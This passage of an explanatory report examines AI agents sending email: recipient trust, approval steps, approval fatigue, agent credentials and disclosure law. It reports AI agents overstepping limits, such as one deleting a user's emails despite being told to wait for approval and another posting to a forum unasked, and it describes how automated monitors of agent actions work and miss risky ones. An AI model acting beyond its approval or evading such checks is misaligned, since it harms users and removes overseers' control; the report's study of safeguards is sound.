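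The model also shows how a label could help a recipient. Suppose an electricity supplier's staff and its AI agent each write half the replies from support@example.com, and 1% of the staff's replies and 5% of the agent's are unsound, so 3% are unsound overall. A customer who can't tell them apart should check every reply, including the staff replies that don't need checking. If the supplier labelled the agent's replies, she could act on the staff's at once and check only the agent's.

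In this example, recipients are right to trust a message less when it is labeled as AI-written, but they would be wrong to do so if the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff. The experiments that used identical texts don't show which case is more common, because they removed any difference in quality between human and AI writing.

Some evidence suggests that AI labels lead people to check what they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a short one or a detailed one. Their trust fell only with the detailed disclosure, but they looked up sources more often with either disclosure than with none. A short label might encourage checking without much harming the sender's reputation, though a study of 40 news readers is weak evidence of how customers will treat their email.

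Real recipients don't know *p* and have to guess it from experience. Say a customer gets 20 emails a year from her supplier. If 1% are unsound, she has about an 82% chance of getting no unsound ones all year. If 3% are, the chance is still about 54%. She could easily keep acting on the emails at once long after that had stopped being worthwhile. She can learn only from the mistakes she discovers, and she could also overreact to a single unsound message from an address whose messages are nearly always sound.

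### Trust in email itself

Distrust could also spread from particular senders to the whole channel. Cardon expects this to happen as AI writing becomes impossible to recognise, because people will then suspect that AI wrote any message they get. Joos and colleagues did not find this, since their participants still assumed by default that a person had written what they read. But they were reading social network posts, and a customer who has just lost money to a false invoice may be less willing to assume that a person wrote the emails she gets.

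The available survey evidence is mostly about attacks. Osterman Research's *Rebuilding Trust in Digital Communications* (2026) reports that 88% of the organisations surveyed had, in the previous year, suffered at least one security incident that undermined trust in digital communication. Among respondents, 30% named phishing as the most significant threat to that trust, almost three times as many as named any other threat. On average, 58% thought that checks such as spotting a phishing email had become harder over the year.

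The email security company IRONSCALES commissioned the survey, and it has an interest in alarming answers. More importantly, the respondents described threats to their organisations, not how readily they or their customers act on an email from a bank or a university. The survey also asked them to compare the present with their memory of a year earlier, instead of asking the same question in both years.

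None of these studies followed the same recipients over several years or repeatedly measured their trust in institutional email. The claim that AI agents are reducing this trust is therefore inferred from short experiments and arithmetic like that above, not measured directly. A company could measure part of the effect by recording how many customers phone to ask whether an email is genuine. It would have to account for changes in the amount of fraud, since more forged invoices would prompt the same calls even if the company's own agent made no mistakes.

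## Human approval before sending: from Hawaii's missile alert to Claude's Gmail settings

To reduce the number of wrong messages that reach its customers, a company can add an approval step, which holds a message until a person or an automated check releases it. One of the best-documented cases of a missing approval step involved no AI. On January 13, 2018, a single employee sent a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii.

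### One officer and a confirmation box

In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) described the events for the US Federal Communications Commission. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill by phoning the officers on duty and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it departed from the script and included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 the officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test alerts. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

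The software therefore had a confirmation step, but a weak one. The question was the same for tests and live alerts, and the alert's text did not appear beside it. It also went to the person who had just made the decision. That can catch a slip, such as a click on the wrong line of a menu, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will answer that they are sure. (The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out a slip.)

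The other officers in the room had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. That is convincing, because any of the officers present would have objected. A second approval would have helped less if everyone in the room had misheard the recording.

Staff realised the mistake at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm. At 8:12 they cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but could not remove the warning from phones that had already shown it. The agency announced on social media at 8:20 that there was no threat. The governor repeated this at 8:24, and said he could not post sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. A correction went out over the alert system at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert. Nobody had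 planned for a false alert, so staff had to decide which type of message to use and write it. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

The agency then required two officers to validate every alert and test, and it prepared a template for corrections. The FCC's general advice was narrower. McGinnis recommended that a second person validate high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population. A second validation takes time, which matters in a real emergency. A company that sends thousands of routine emails faces a milder version of this trade-off.

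### Claude's Gmail settings

Anthropic's Gmail connector could draft emails for some time before Anthropic added sending in August 2026. Schoon described the change as a big step for the assistant in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. Claude asked for approval by default, but users could choose to let it send emails without approval.

Anthropic has since added an exception to this default. Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode it can do all three without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

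Many people now use Auto mode without having chosen it. Anthropic announced in an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Someone on one of these plans who never changes a setting may therefore not be asked for approval before an email is sent. To approve each email, she can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

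Owners of business accounts have firmer control. They can set each action a connector can take to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organisation, and members cannot override a restriction. Anthropic suggests, for example, letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. An owner could also allow drafting but block sending, which is not possible with Google's own permissions.

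Claude can also operate websites, including webmail, through a browser extension. One version of the extension defaults to Auto mode, but Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider Manual mode, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you". Even in Manual mode, a user can choose "Allow all for this website". On a webmail site, that would presumably let Claude send later messages without the user approving each one.

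Anthropic's most detailed explanation of the automated check is for Claude Code, its programming tool. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reviews the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, but does not receive Claude's explanations or the documents Claude has read. This prevents Claude from persuading the reviewing model to make a bad decision, and prevents hidden instructions in the documents from reaching that model.

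However, the reviewing model can't compare a statement with its source. Suppose an employee asks Claude to tell a customer when her refund will arrive. Claude reads a policy that allows thirty days but writes "five". If the check for email works like the one for code, the reviewing model would receive the request and the email but not the policy. The check looks for destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, and a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary reply is unlikely to trigger it.

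Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The agent that posted on Meta's forum seems to have made a similar mistake.

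### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft provide

ChatGPT can also send email from a connected account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels: ask about everything, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow all actions. It lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review. When an action needs approval, the user sees a card describing it and can decline it or allow it once. Some users can also allow later actions without further prompts, but OpenAI does not offer members of company workspaces a permanent "Always allow".

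These settings apply to ChatGPT conversations. Agents that a company sets up in its workspace have separate controls, which OpenAI lets each agent's builder set within the company's policies. An administrator who has checked only the conversation settings therefore doesn't know whether the company's agents ask for approval before sending messages.

Google's assistant Gemini told a tester that it could not send messages directly, according to TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. Google also offers Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks and can use connected apps. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says some tasks in the live web browser may require confirmation, and warns that an offline user may be unable to stop a scheduled action from completing an unintended task. Another Google agent, Gemini Spark,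 asks for confirmation before every task that involves web browsing, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

Approving a task is a weaker check than approving each message. Someone who approves "Chase the unpaid invoices" could be authorizing two emails or forty, without having read any of them.

Microsoft's business mail system, Exchange, has had an approval step since long before AI agents. An administrator can write a rule that holds certain messages, such as those to outside addresses, until a named person or the sender's manager approves them. Exchange applies the rule itself, so the rule covers messages from employees and from any vendor's agents, as long as they go through Exchange. However, the approver may know little about why an agent wrote a message, and may not try to find out when thirty emails are waiting.

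### What each design catches

Companies can combine several kinds of check, which are good at catching different mistakes:

| Design | Catches | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only, so that a person must send each message | Messages nobody wanted, and errors the sender notices | Errors the sender doesn't recognise |
| Approval of every message | The same, with less work per message | Errors that arrive after the approver has stopped reading closely |
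| Approval for certain recipients or topics | Expensive mistakes that somebody foresaw | Mistakes outside the listed categories |
| A second approver | One person's false belief, as in Hawaii | Errors that both people would make |
| Delayed sending | Mistakes that somebody notices within the delay | Mistakes that nobody is looking for |
| Automated review | Known warning signs, at any hour and volume | Plausible false statements |

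Either of the first two designs would have stopped the email that Instinct sent without asking Stanton. They differ mainly in how much effort the owner needs to send a message. She has to open a draft in her mailbox, where it looks much as it will to the recipient, but an approval request only requires her to press a button.

Delaying a message is easy, and Gmail already lets senders undo one for up to 30 seconds. But a delay helps only if something prompts a person to look. In Hawaii, staff recognised the mistake about a minute after the alert went out, when the alarm on the officer's phone alerted them. A two-minute hold would not have given them that warning, because the phone would have stayed silent until the alert was sent. The same problem arises when an agent works overnight and nobody is watching its outbox.

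### An email that went back for changes

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, published the activity log of an agent that writes group emails for a company, such as policy updates and invitations. In the logged run, from October 2025, the approval step worked as follows:

1. The agent received a request to generate and send an email, and a language model drafted it.
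2. The software read the agent's approval settings, which required approval from the person who had started the task, after the draft was complete.
3. A language model read the progress log and judged that the draft was complete.
4. The software created an approval task for that person, and the agent waited.
5. The person asked for changes instead of approving, including a new event date of October 31.
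6. The language model began a new draft.

The log doesn't show whether the agent had got the date wrong or the organiser had changed it. Either way, the pause kept an invitation with the wrong date from going to the whole group.

In the sixth step, the model rewrites the whole email instead of making only the few changes the organiser asked for, so it might drop a sentence or alter the venue. The second draft therefore needs its own approval, and the organiser has to read all of it, not just check the date.

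The third step relies on a model to judge whether a draft exists, though an ordinary software test would be enough. If the model were wrong, the request for approval might come late or not at all.

The person who approved the email in this run had also asked for it. She can tell whether the agent understood her, but she probably won't notice her own mistakes, such as a promise the company can't keep. Cheng and colleagues point out that legal, communications and management staff usually help approve group emails. For important announcements, one of them could be a second approver.

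The same researchers apply their approach to a customer service agent in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026). One of their example rules requires approval before the agent emails an outside recipient who is not on a trusted list. They class it as a "hard" rule, which blocks the action or passes it to a person whenever its condition applies, while "soft" rules only add a warning for a later judgment. The researchers have not tested the framework in a working company. A support desk would have to adapt the rule, because nearly all its recipients are outsiders. It might instead require approval for any reply that promises money or changes somebody's contact details.

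### What the approver has to see

The European Union's rules for online payments offer a useful model of approval. The payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the payer's authentication is valid only for that amount and payee. If either changes, the payer must authenticate again.

For email, the equivalent is to show the approver every recipient's address, the full text and any attachments, and to cancel the approval if the agent changes any of them. Addresses matter because a display name such as "Sarah" may belong to a client or a colleague. An approval request that named the channel would probably have kept Mac's bank balances out of his company's Slack, but one that read "Post the monthly report?" might not have.

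In TechRadar's test of ChatGPT, the tester clicked "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow". The text was apparently hidden unless the user opened it, which saves space on the screen but makes it easier to approve an email unread. ChatGPT also failed to attach a file in that test. If an email refers to an attachment, the approver needs to see whether there is one.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they see the complete text. A reviewer at the electricity supplier who reads "you will receive your refund within five days" can't tell that this is wrong unless she knows that the supplier takes thirty. She would catch more such errors if the software showed the relevant policy or billing record beside the draft.

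### Approval that the agent cannot forget

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting her emails anyway. She wrote on X that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox. She said her real inbox contained so much text that the software had to condense the agent's history into a summary, which left out her instruction. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the text the agent was working from, so nothing else prevented the deletions once it was gone.

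The case concerns deleting, but an instruction not to send without asking can disappear in the same way. An approval step is more reliable when it is built into the software between the model and the mailbox. The software passes an email to the mail provider only when it has a record of approval for that email, even if the model loses or misapplies the rule. Anthropic's organisation-wide settings and Microsoft's mail rules work this way, but AI Village's approval step relies on the agents to ask.

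Software can't make the person on the other side of the approval step pay attention, however.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Most of the published figures come from programming. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission; it had earlier reported 93%. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, probably in part because a plan arrives once, at a natural pause, while requests for permission can interrupt the work dozens of times a day.

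Most requests are harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment run for Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

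The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. They might have been more careful if mistakes had consequences for them. An email in one's own name is also easier to read than a computer command. The 13.6% figure therefore can't be applied to email, but the decline over a session is likely to be a problem for anyone who approves hundreds of replies a day. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was using the study to justify a new default.

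In this experiment, a person and an automated check together would have caught barely more than the check alone. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of them, so the combined rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89%. The commands that the check missed apparently looked harmless to people too.

A person may become less careful when an automated system helps, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what such a system reports. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) that people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" above a draft may likewise read it less closely.

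Frequent requests also lead people to switch approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. An automated check is an improvement for those users, but Anthropic conceded when it introduced Auto mode that the change is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reads every request.

Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* recommends a middle course, in which the user approves everything at first and relaxes the settings once she is comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. This is reasonable, but it takes longer than most people would expect. If 2% of an agent's emails are wrong, the first 30 still have a 55% chance of all being correct. The user needs to see about 150 emails without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and she has to check the facts in each one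 as well as the tone.

### Two hundred messages a day

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent drafts 200 replies a day and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. An employee reviews them all and corrects 70% of the wrong ones, an average of 2.8 a day, so the other 1.2 go out. Over 250 working days, customers receive about 300 wrong messages, compared with 1,000 without review.

Having an employee review each draft may be enough to preserve customers' trust in the sender. If a customer takes three minutes to check a message and two and a half hours to fix a mistake, checking every message saves her time only when more than about 2% are wrong. The supplier's replies are at about that level without review. With review, 0.6% are wrong, so she can sensibly act on them without checking. At 30 seconds a draft, the employee would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day reviewing 200 replies, while 200 customers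 checking their own would spend ten hours between them.

The result depends mostly on how many errors the reviewer catches:

| Arrangement | Wrong messages sent per day |
|---|---|
| No review | 4.0 |
| One reviewer who catches 5% | 3.8 |
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 1.2 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70%, independently | 0.36 |

The 5% is the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands late in a session. A reviewer as tired as that would add almost nothing except delay. The last row is optimistic, because two employees with the same training will often overlook the same errors. If they overlooked exactly the same ones, the second reviewer would make no difference.

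Reviewing only some messages can work nearly as well as reviewing all of them. Suppose a rule holds only the 40 replies that mention a sum or a date, and these include three of the four wrong ones. If the reviewer catches 90% of those three because she has more time for each reply, an average of 1.3 wrong messages go out per day, and she reads only a fifth as many replies. The gain disappears if the rule misses too many of the wrong replies, so the supplier would need to check a random sample of the other 160 occasionally.

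The supplier can't tell from its reviewer's approval rate how attentive she is, because she approves 98.6% of the drafts if she catches 70% of the errors and 100% if she reads nothing. It could find out by adding a few drafts with known errors to her queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with the testers, and setting the software to block those drafts even if she approves them.

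## Separate addresses, credentials and labels for agents

A customer can't tell whether an employee checked an agent's reply before it was sent, so she can't trust checked replies more than unchecked ones. Several proposals would let her see that an agent sent a message, and on whose behalf. Some use fields that have been part of email for decades, while others need new accounts, credentials or laws.

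### Fields that email already has

An email's Sender field can name whoever transmits a message for the author in the From field, so it could name an agent. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, describes the field as identifying "the person or entity that sent the message".

The same standard defines a field called Auto-Submitted, which indicates that an automatic process originated the message. The value "auto-replied" marks a direct answer to another message, and "auto-generated" marks any other automatic message. The sending system can add a comment in brackets to explain why the message was automatic. A notice from the electricity supplier's agent might therefore begin:

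```
From: Example Energy Support <support@example.com>
Sender: Refund Agent <refund-agent@example.com>
To: customer@example.net
Subject: Your refund
Auto-Submitted: auto-generated (written and sent by an AI agent)
```

Some institutions already fill in both fields. *Last Call* (2024), a notice from the IETF, which publishes email standards, has a secretary's address in the Sender field and "auto-generated" in the Auto-Submitted field.

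These fields prove very little because the sending system writes them and can omit or falsify them. DMARC does not verify them, since it checks only the domain in the From field. If the supplier's DKIM signature covers the fields, a receiving system can verify that nobody altered them in transit, but not that they are accurate.

Auto-Submitted also does not fit AI agents well, since Moore had out-of-office replies and virus scanners in mind. Messages from a billing template and a language model would get the same value, and only the optional comment would distinguish them. It is unclear how to label an email that a model writes and a person sends, because the standard prohibits the automatic values on "manually generated messages" and does not cover mixed cases.

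Automatic responders should not answer a message with either automatic value, a rule that stops two programs from replying to each other forever. But if the supplier's agent writes to a landlord's agent to arrange a meter reading and labels the message honestly, a landlord's agent that follows the rule will ignore it. Companies whose agents need to correspond with other agents therefore have a reason to leave the field out.

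### What readers see

Auto-Submitted is mainly for other software, so it usually stays in the technical headers, but recipients sometimes see the Sender field. According to Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*, when a delegate sends a message on behalf of a group, the From line shows both names, joined by "on behalf of". Recipients who use other mail programs may not see this. In a forum discussion, *Outlook/O365 "sent on behalf" behaviour*, one user reported that the wording appeared inside the company but not for recipients on Google's mail service. Somebody who tested it found that Outlook showed the sender and Gmail showed only the author. This is anecdotal, and Gmail may have changed since, but it fits Herr and Levine's complaint that mail programs treat the Sender field inconsistently.

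According to Google's *Extra info next to sender's name*, Gmail shows "via" and a website's name beside the sender if the domain that sent the message doesn't match the one in the From address. This could reveal an agent that runs on its developer's servers. However, the label would look the same for a newsletter service, and it would tend to disappear once the company set up SPF and DKIM for the agent's mail.

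Gmail also stops showing a sender's address beside the name once the recipient has emailed that sender or saved the contact. After that, an address such as refund-agent@example.com would no longer identify the agent, so the display name would have to. In 2004 Moore recommended that an automatic service use a display name that describes it and an address that reaches the person who maintains it. Following that advice would have helped the readers who blamed Anthropic for the email to Rob Pike, which named the Claude model but not the organisation running it.

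Mail programs could display more about the sender, but phones have little room for it, and it may not help people much. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that the mobile apps of only 4 out of 28 email services showed any warning about forged messages. *Falling for Phishing* (2021) reports that people confused the display name, the parts of the address and the reply-to address, and concludes that simply highlighting the sender's details may not be useful. Two addresses joined by "on behalf of" would give people more to confuse. They would probably find "An AI agent wrote this for Example Energy" easier to understand.

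### Accounts of an agent's own

Giving an agent its own account can help the organisation even if recipients never notice. Microsoft lets companies register agents as separate identities in Entra, its system for managing accounts, and give them user accounts with mailboxes. An administrator can then disable an agent without locking an employee out.

Other companies sell inboxes for agents. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, describes MachineMail, which launched around the start of November 2026. Its inboxes let agents sign up for services, receive login codes and reply to anyone. The service scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely considers this an admission of how exposed such an inbox is. Strangers who receive the agent's messages get no similar protection. An address on an inbox seller's domain shows them only that somebody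 opened an account there.

Neely also welcomes a product called AgentKit, which runs each of an agent's actions as the person who granted access instead of through a shared service account, so that "authority stays with a human". This usefully limits the agent to that person's permissions. But acting as a person can conceal the agent from everyone else, as happened with Shane Mac's bank report. Ideally, an agent would act with a person's permission but send messages under its own name. "Send on Behalf" can make this possible if the agent has its own account and the recipient's mail program displays the agent's name.

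Customers may trust an agent's messages less if they come from a separate address. Those who have dealt with support@example.com for years have no history with refund-agent@example.com, and they may also be wary simply because they know an AI wrote the message. They might phone to check a correct refund notice, which wastes their time and the company's. A reliable agent could still earn its own reputation.

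Moving the agent to a different domain would be worse, because example-agents.com looks to customers like the domains fraudsters register to imitate a company. If the supplier taught customers to accept it, fraudsters could fool them more easily with a similar domain.

### Credentials that name the principal

An address identifies an account, but it doesn't show what the organisation has allowed the account's user to do. In an early proposal, *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, much as each Boeing 747 has one. Anyone dealing with the instance could use it to look up information about the system. Chan and colleagues thought the idea most warranted where AI systems make financial transactions or contact real people. With such an identifier, a customer complaining about a reply could point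 the supplier to the exact run that produced it, even if thousands of runs used the same model.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, added permission to identity. In their proposal, a third party can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and whether the agent has permission for the particular action. The user is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it represents. For a refund email, a system along these lines might work as follows:

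1. The supplier signs a credential stating that the refund agent may answer customers for Example Energy about refunds of up to £200, until midnight.
2. The agent's software attaches the credential to a reply and signs the reply with the agent's own key.
3. The customer's mail program checks both signatures and asks the supplier's system whether the credential is still valid.
4. The program displays "AI agent, authorised by Example Energy to answer refund questions".

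This would tell the customer much more than a DMARC pass. It would establish that the supplier had authorised an agent to write about refunds, though not that the supplier stood behind every sentence. A promise to pay in five days instead of thirty would still pass the check, because it is about a refund. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that it is easier to limit which resources an agent can reach than to limit everything it might do. The supplier can keep its refund agent out of the payroll files with a simple rule, but has no similarly simple way to block every misleading sentence.

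Signed credentials work better for payments than for email, because software can compare an amount and a payee with what the user approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. The paper proposes a stricter system that checks an agent's authority against the same company record that governs human staff, each time somebody is about to rely on that authority. The system also counts each transaction against an overall limit. An agent allowed to approve refunds of up to £200 each, with an overall limit of £5,000, therefore couldn't approve fifty £200 refunds.

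Email could use a similar method. The supplier's billing software could sign the refund's amount and date as separate data, and the agent could write the text around them. If the mail program showed the signed date above the text, the customer could see that the date contradicted the agent's promise. This would work only for facts that the company already has in a database.

Credentials also need rules for passing permission on and taking it back. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can prevent an agent from giving another agent broader permissions than it has itself. In some designs, though, a model helps choose the original scope, and cryptography can't correct a scope that was too broad to begin with. The survey also describes a design in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains. This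 is convenient when two departments use the same agent, but if a manager withdrew her permission after a bad email, the agent might still be able to send messages under a colleague's permission.

Someone has to decide what an agent may do before issuing it a credential, even if no recipient ever checks that credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that delegation to agents is often implicit, meaning the software infers permission from an instruction or the session. At Meta, a credential with separate permissions for drafting and posting would have settled in advance whether the agent could publish its answer on the forum.

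Senders, agent developers and recipients' mail programs would all have to adopt a common format before customers saw any of this. DMARC's slow spread suggests that this would take years. Standards for agents are at an early stage. The draft AI Agent Authentication and Authorization treats an agent as software with delegated authority, and calls for preserving the user's context so that others can audit what happened. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on identifying and authorising agents, mainly those inside organisations. The project would help companies control their agents sooner than it would help customers reading their email.

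### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires some disclosure. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies that provide AI systems which interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amending regulation that gave existing systems until December 2 to meet a separate duty, in Article 50(2), to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The extension does not apply to Article 50(1).

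The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50(1) to agents that manage correspondence. They call for an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and the person it acts for. The second disclosure would matter for an email like the one to Pike, but it goes beyond the basic duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, and a court might not enforce it because the guidelines are not binding.

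The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an agent's email as one example of adequate disclosure. Metadata that the reader can't see is not enough on its own, so an Auto-Submitted field alone would not satisfy the duty. Neither would a vague reference to an "assistant". The Commission also suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store credentials proving an agent's identity and permissions.

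The guidelines treat the ways of sending an email differently:

| Message | Must the recipient learn that it came from an AI? |
|---|---|
| An agent answers a customer and nobody reviews the reply | Yes |
| An employee could have reviewed the reply but didn't | Yes |
| An agent drafts a reply, and an employee properly reviews and sends it | No |
| A personal assistant writes to its owner's contacts without review | Yes |
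| A mail program sends a traditional out-of-office message | No, because it is not an AI system |
| An agent sends a notice from an address that accepts no replies | Unclear, because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange |

Under the third row, a reviewed reply needs no label, which gives companies another reason to add an approval step and a reason to exaggerate how carefully they review. If an employee approves 200 drafts a day without reading them, customers who get the unlabelled replies can't tell that nobody reviewed them properly.

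Providers need not disclose an AI system if its nature is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It points out that people may know AI agents exist without recognising one, and it lists help-desk chatbots among the systems that must be disclosed. One notice before the first exchange is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including complaints handling.

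The duty under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act falls on the provider, which is normally the agent's developer and may be the supplier itself. If the supplier bought the agent and switched off its label, Article 50(1) might not apply to the supplier, although EU consumer law also prohibits misleading customers about a service's main characteristics. National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

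American state laws are narrower. California's 2018 bot law, as originally passed, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so it may not cover ordinary email. In Utah, if a customer clearly asks, a business must disclose that it is using AI. That rule would not have helped Cursor's customers, who had no reason to ask whether Sam was a person. Maine's 2025 law fits that case better because it requires a clear notice whenever a business's chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a human.

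### Messages without a label

Legal duties and technical standards have the most effect on companies that intend to be honest, because a criminal who uses an agent to forge invoices will not label them as AI-generated.

When honest companies label their agents' mail, unlabelled mail also becomes more likely to be fraudulent. Suppose a customer gets 1,000 emails, of which people wrote 600, honest companies' agents wrote 380 and fraudsters' agents wrote 20. Without labels, 2% of her mail is fraudulent. If every honest company labels its agents' mail and the fraudsters don't, 620 emails have no label, and 3.2% of those are fraudulent. She should therefore be slightly more careful with unlabelled mail than before, but she may well be less careful, because an email without an AI label now seems to come from a person.

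Labels are still useful, since the customer also learns that the 380 labelled emails contain no fraud, but only until fraudsters start to copy the label. If customers come to expect "An AI agent wrote this for Example Energy" at the top of a genuine refund notice, a forged notice will look more convincing with the same sentence. The customer can't tell the two sentences apart, but her mail program could if the genuine one came with a credential that the program knew how to check.
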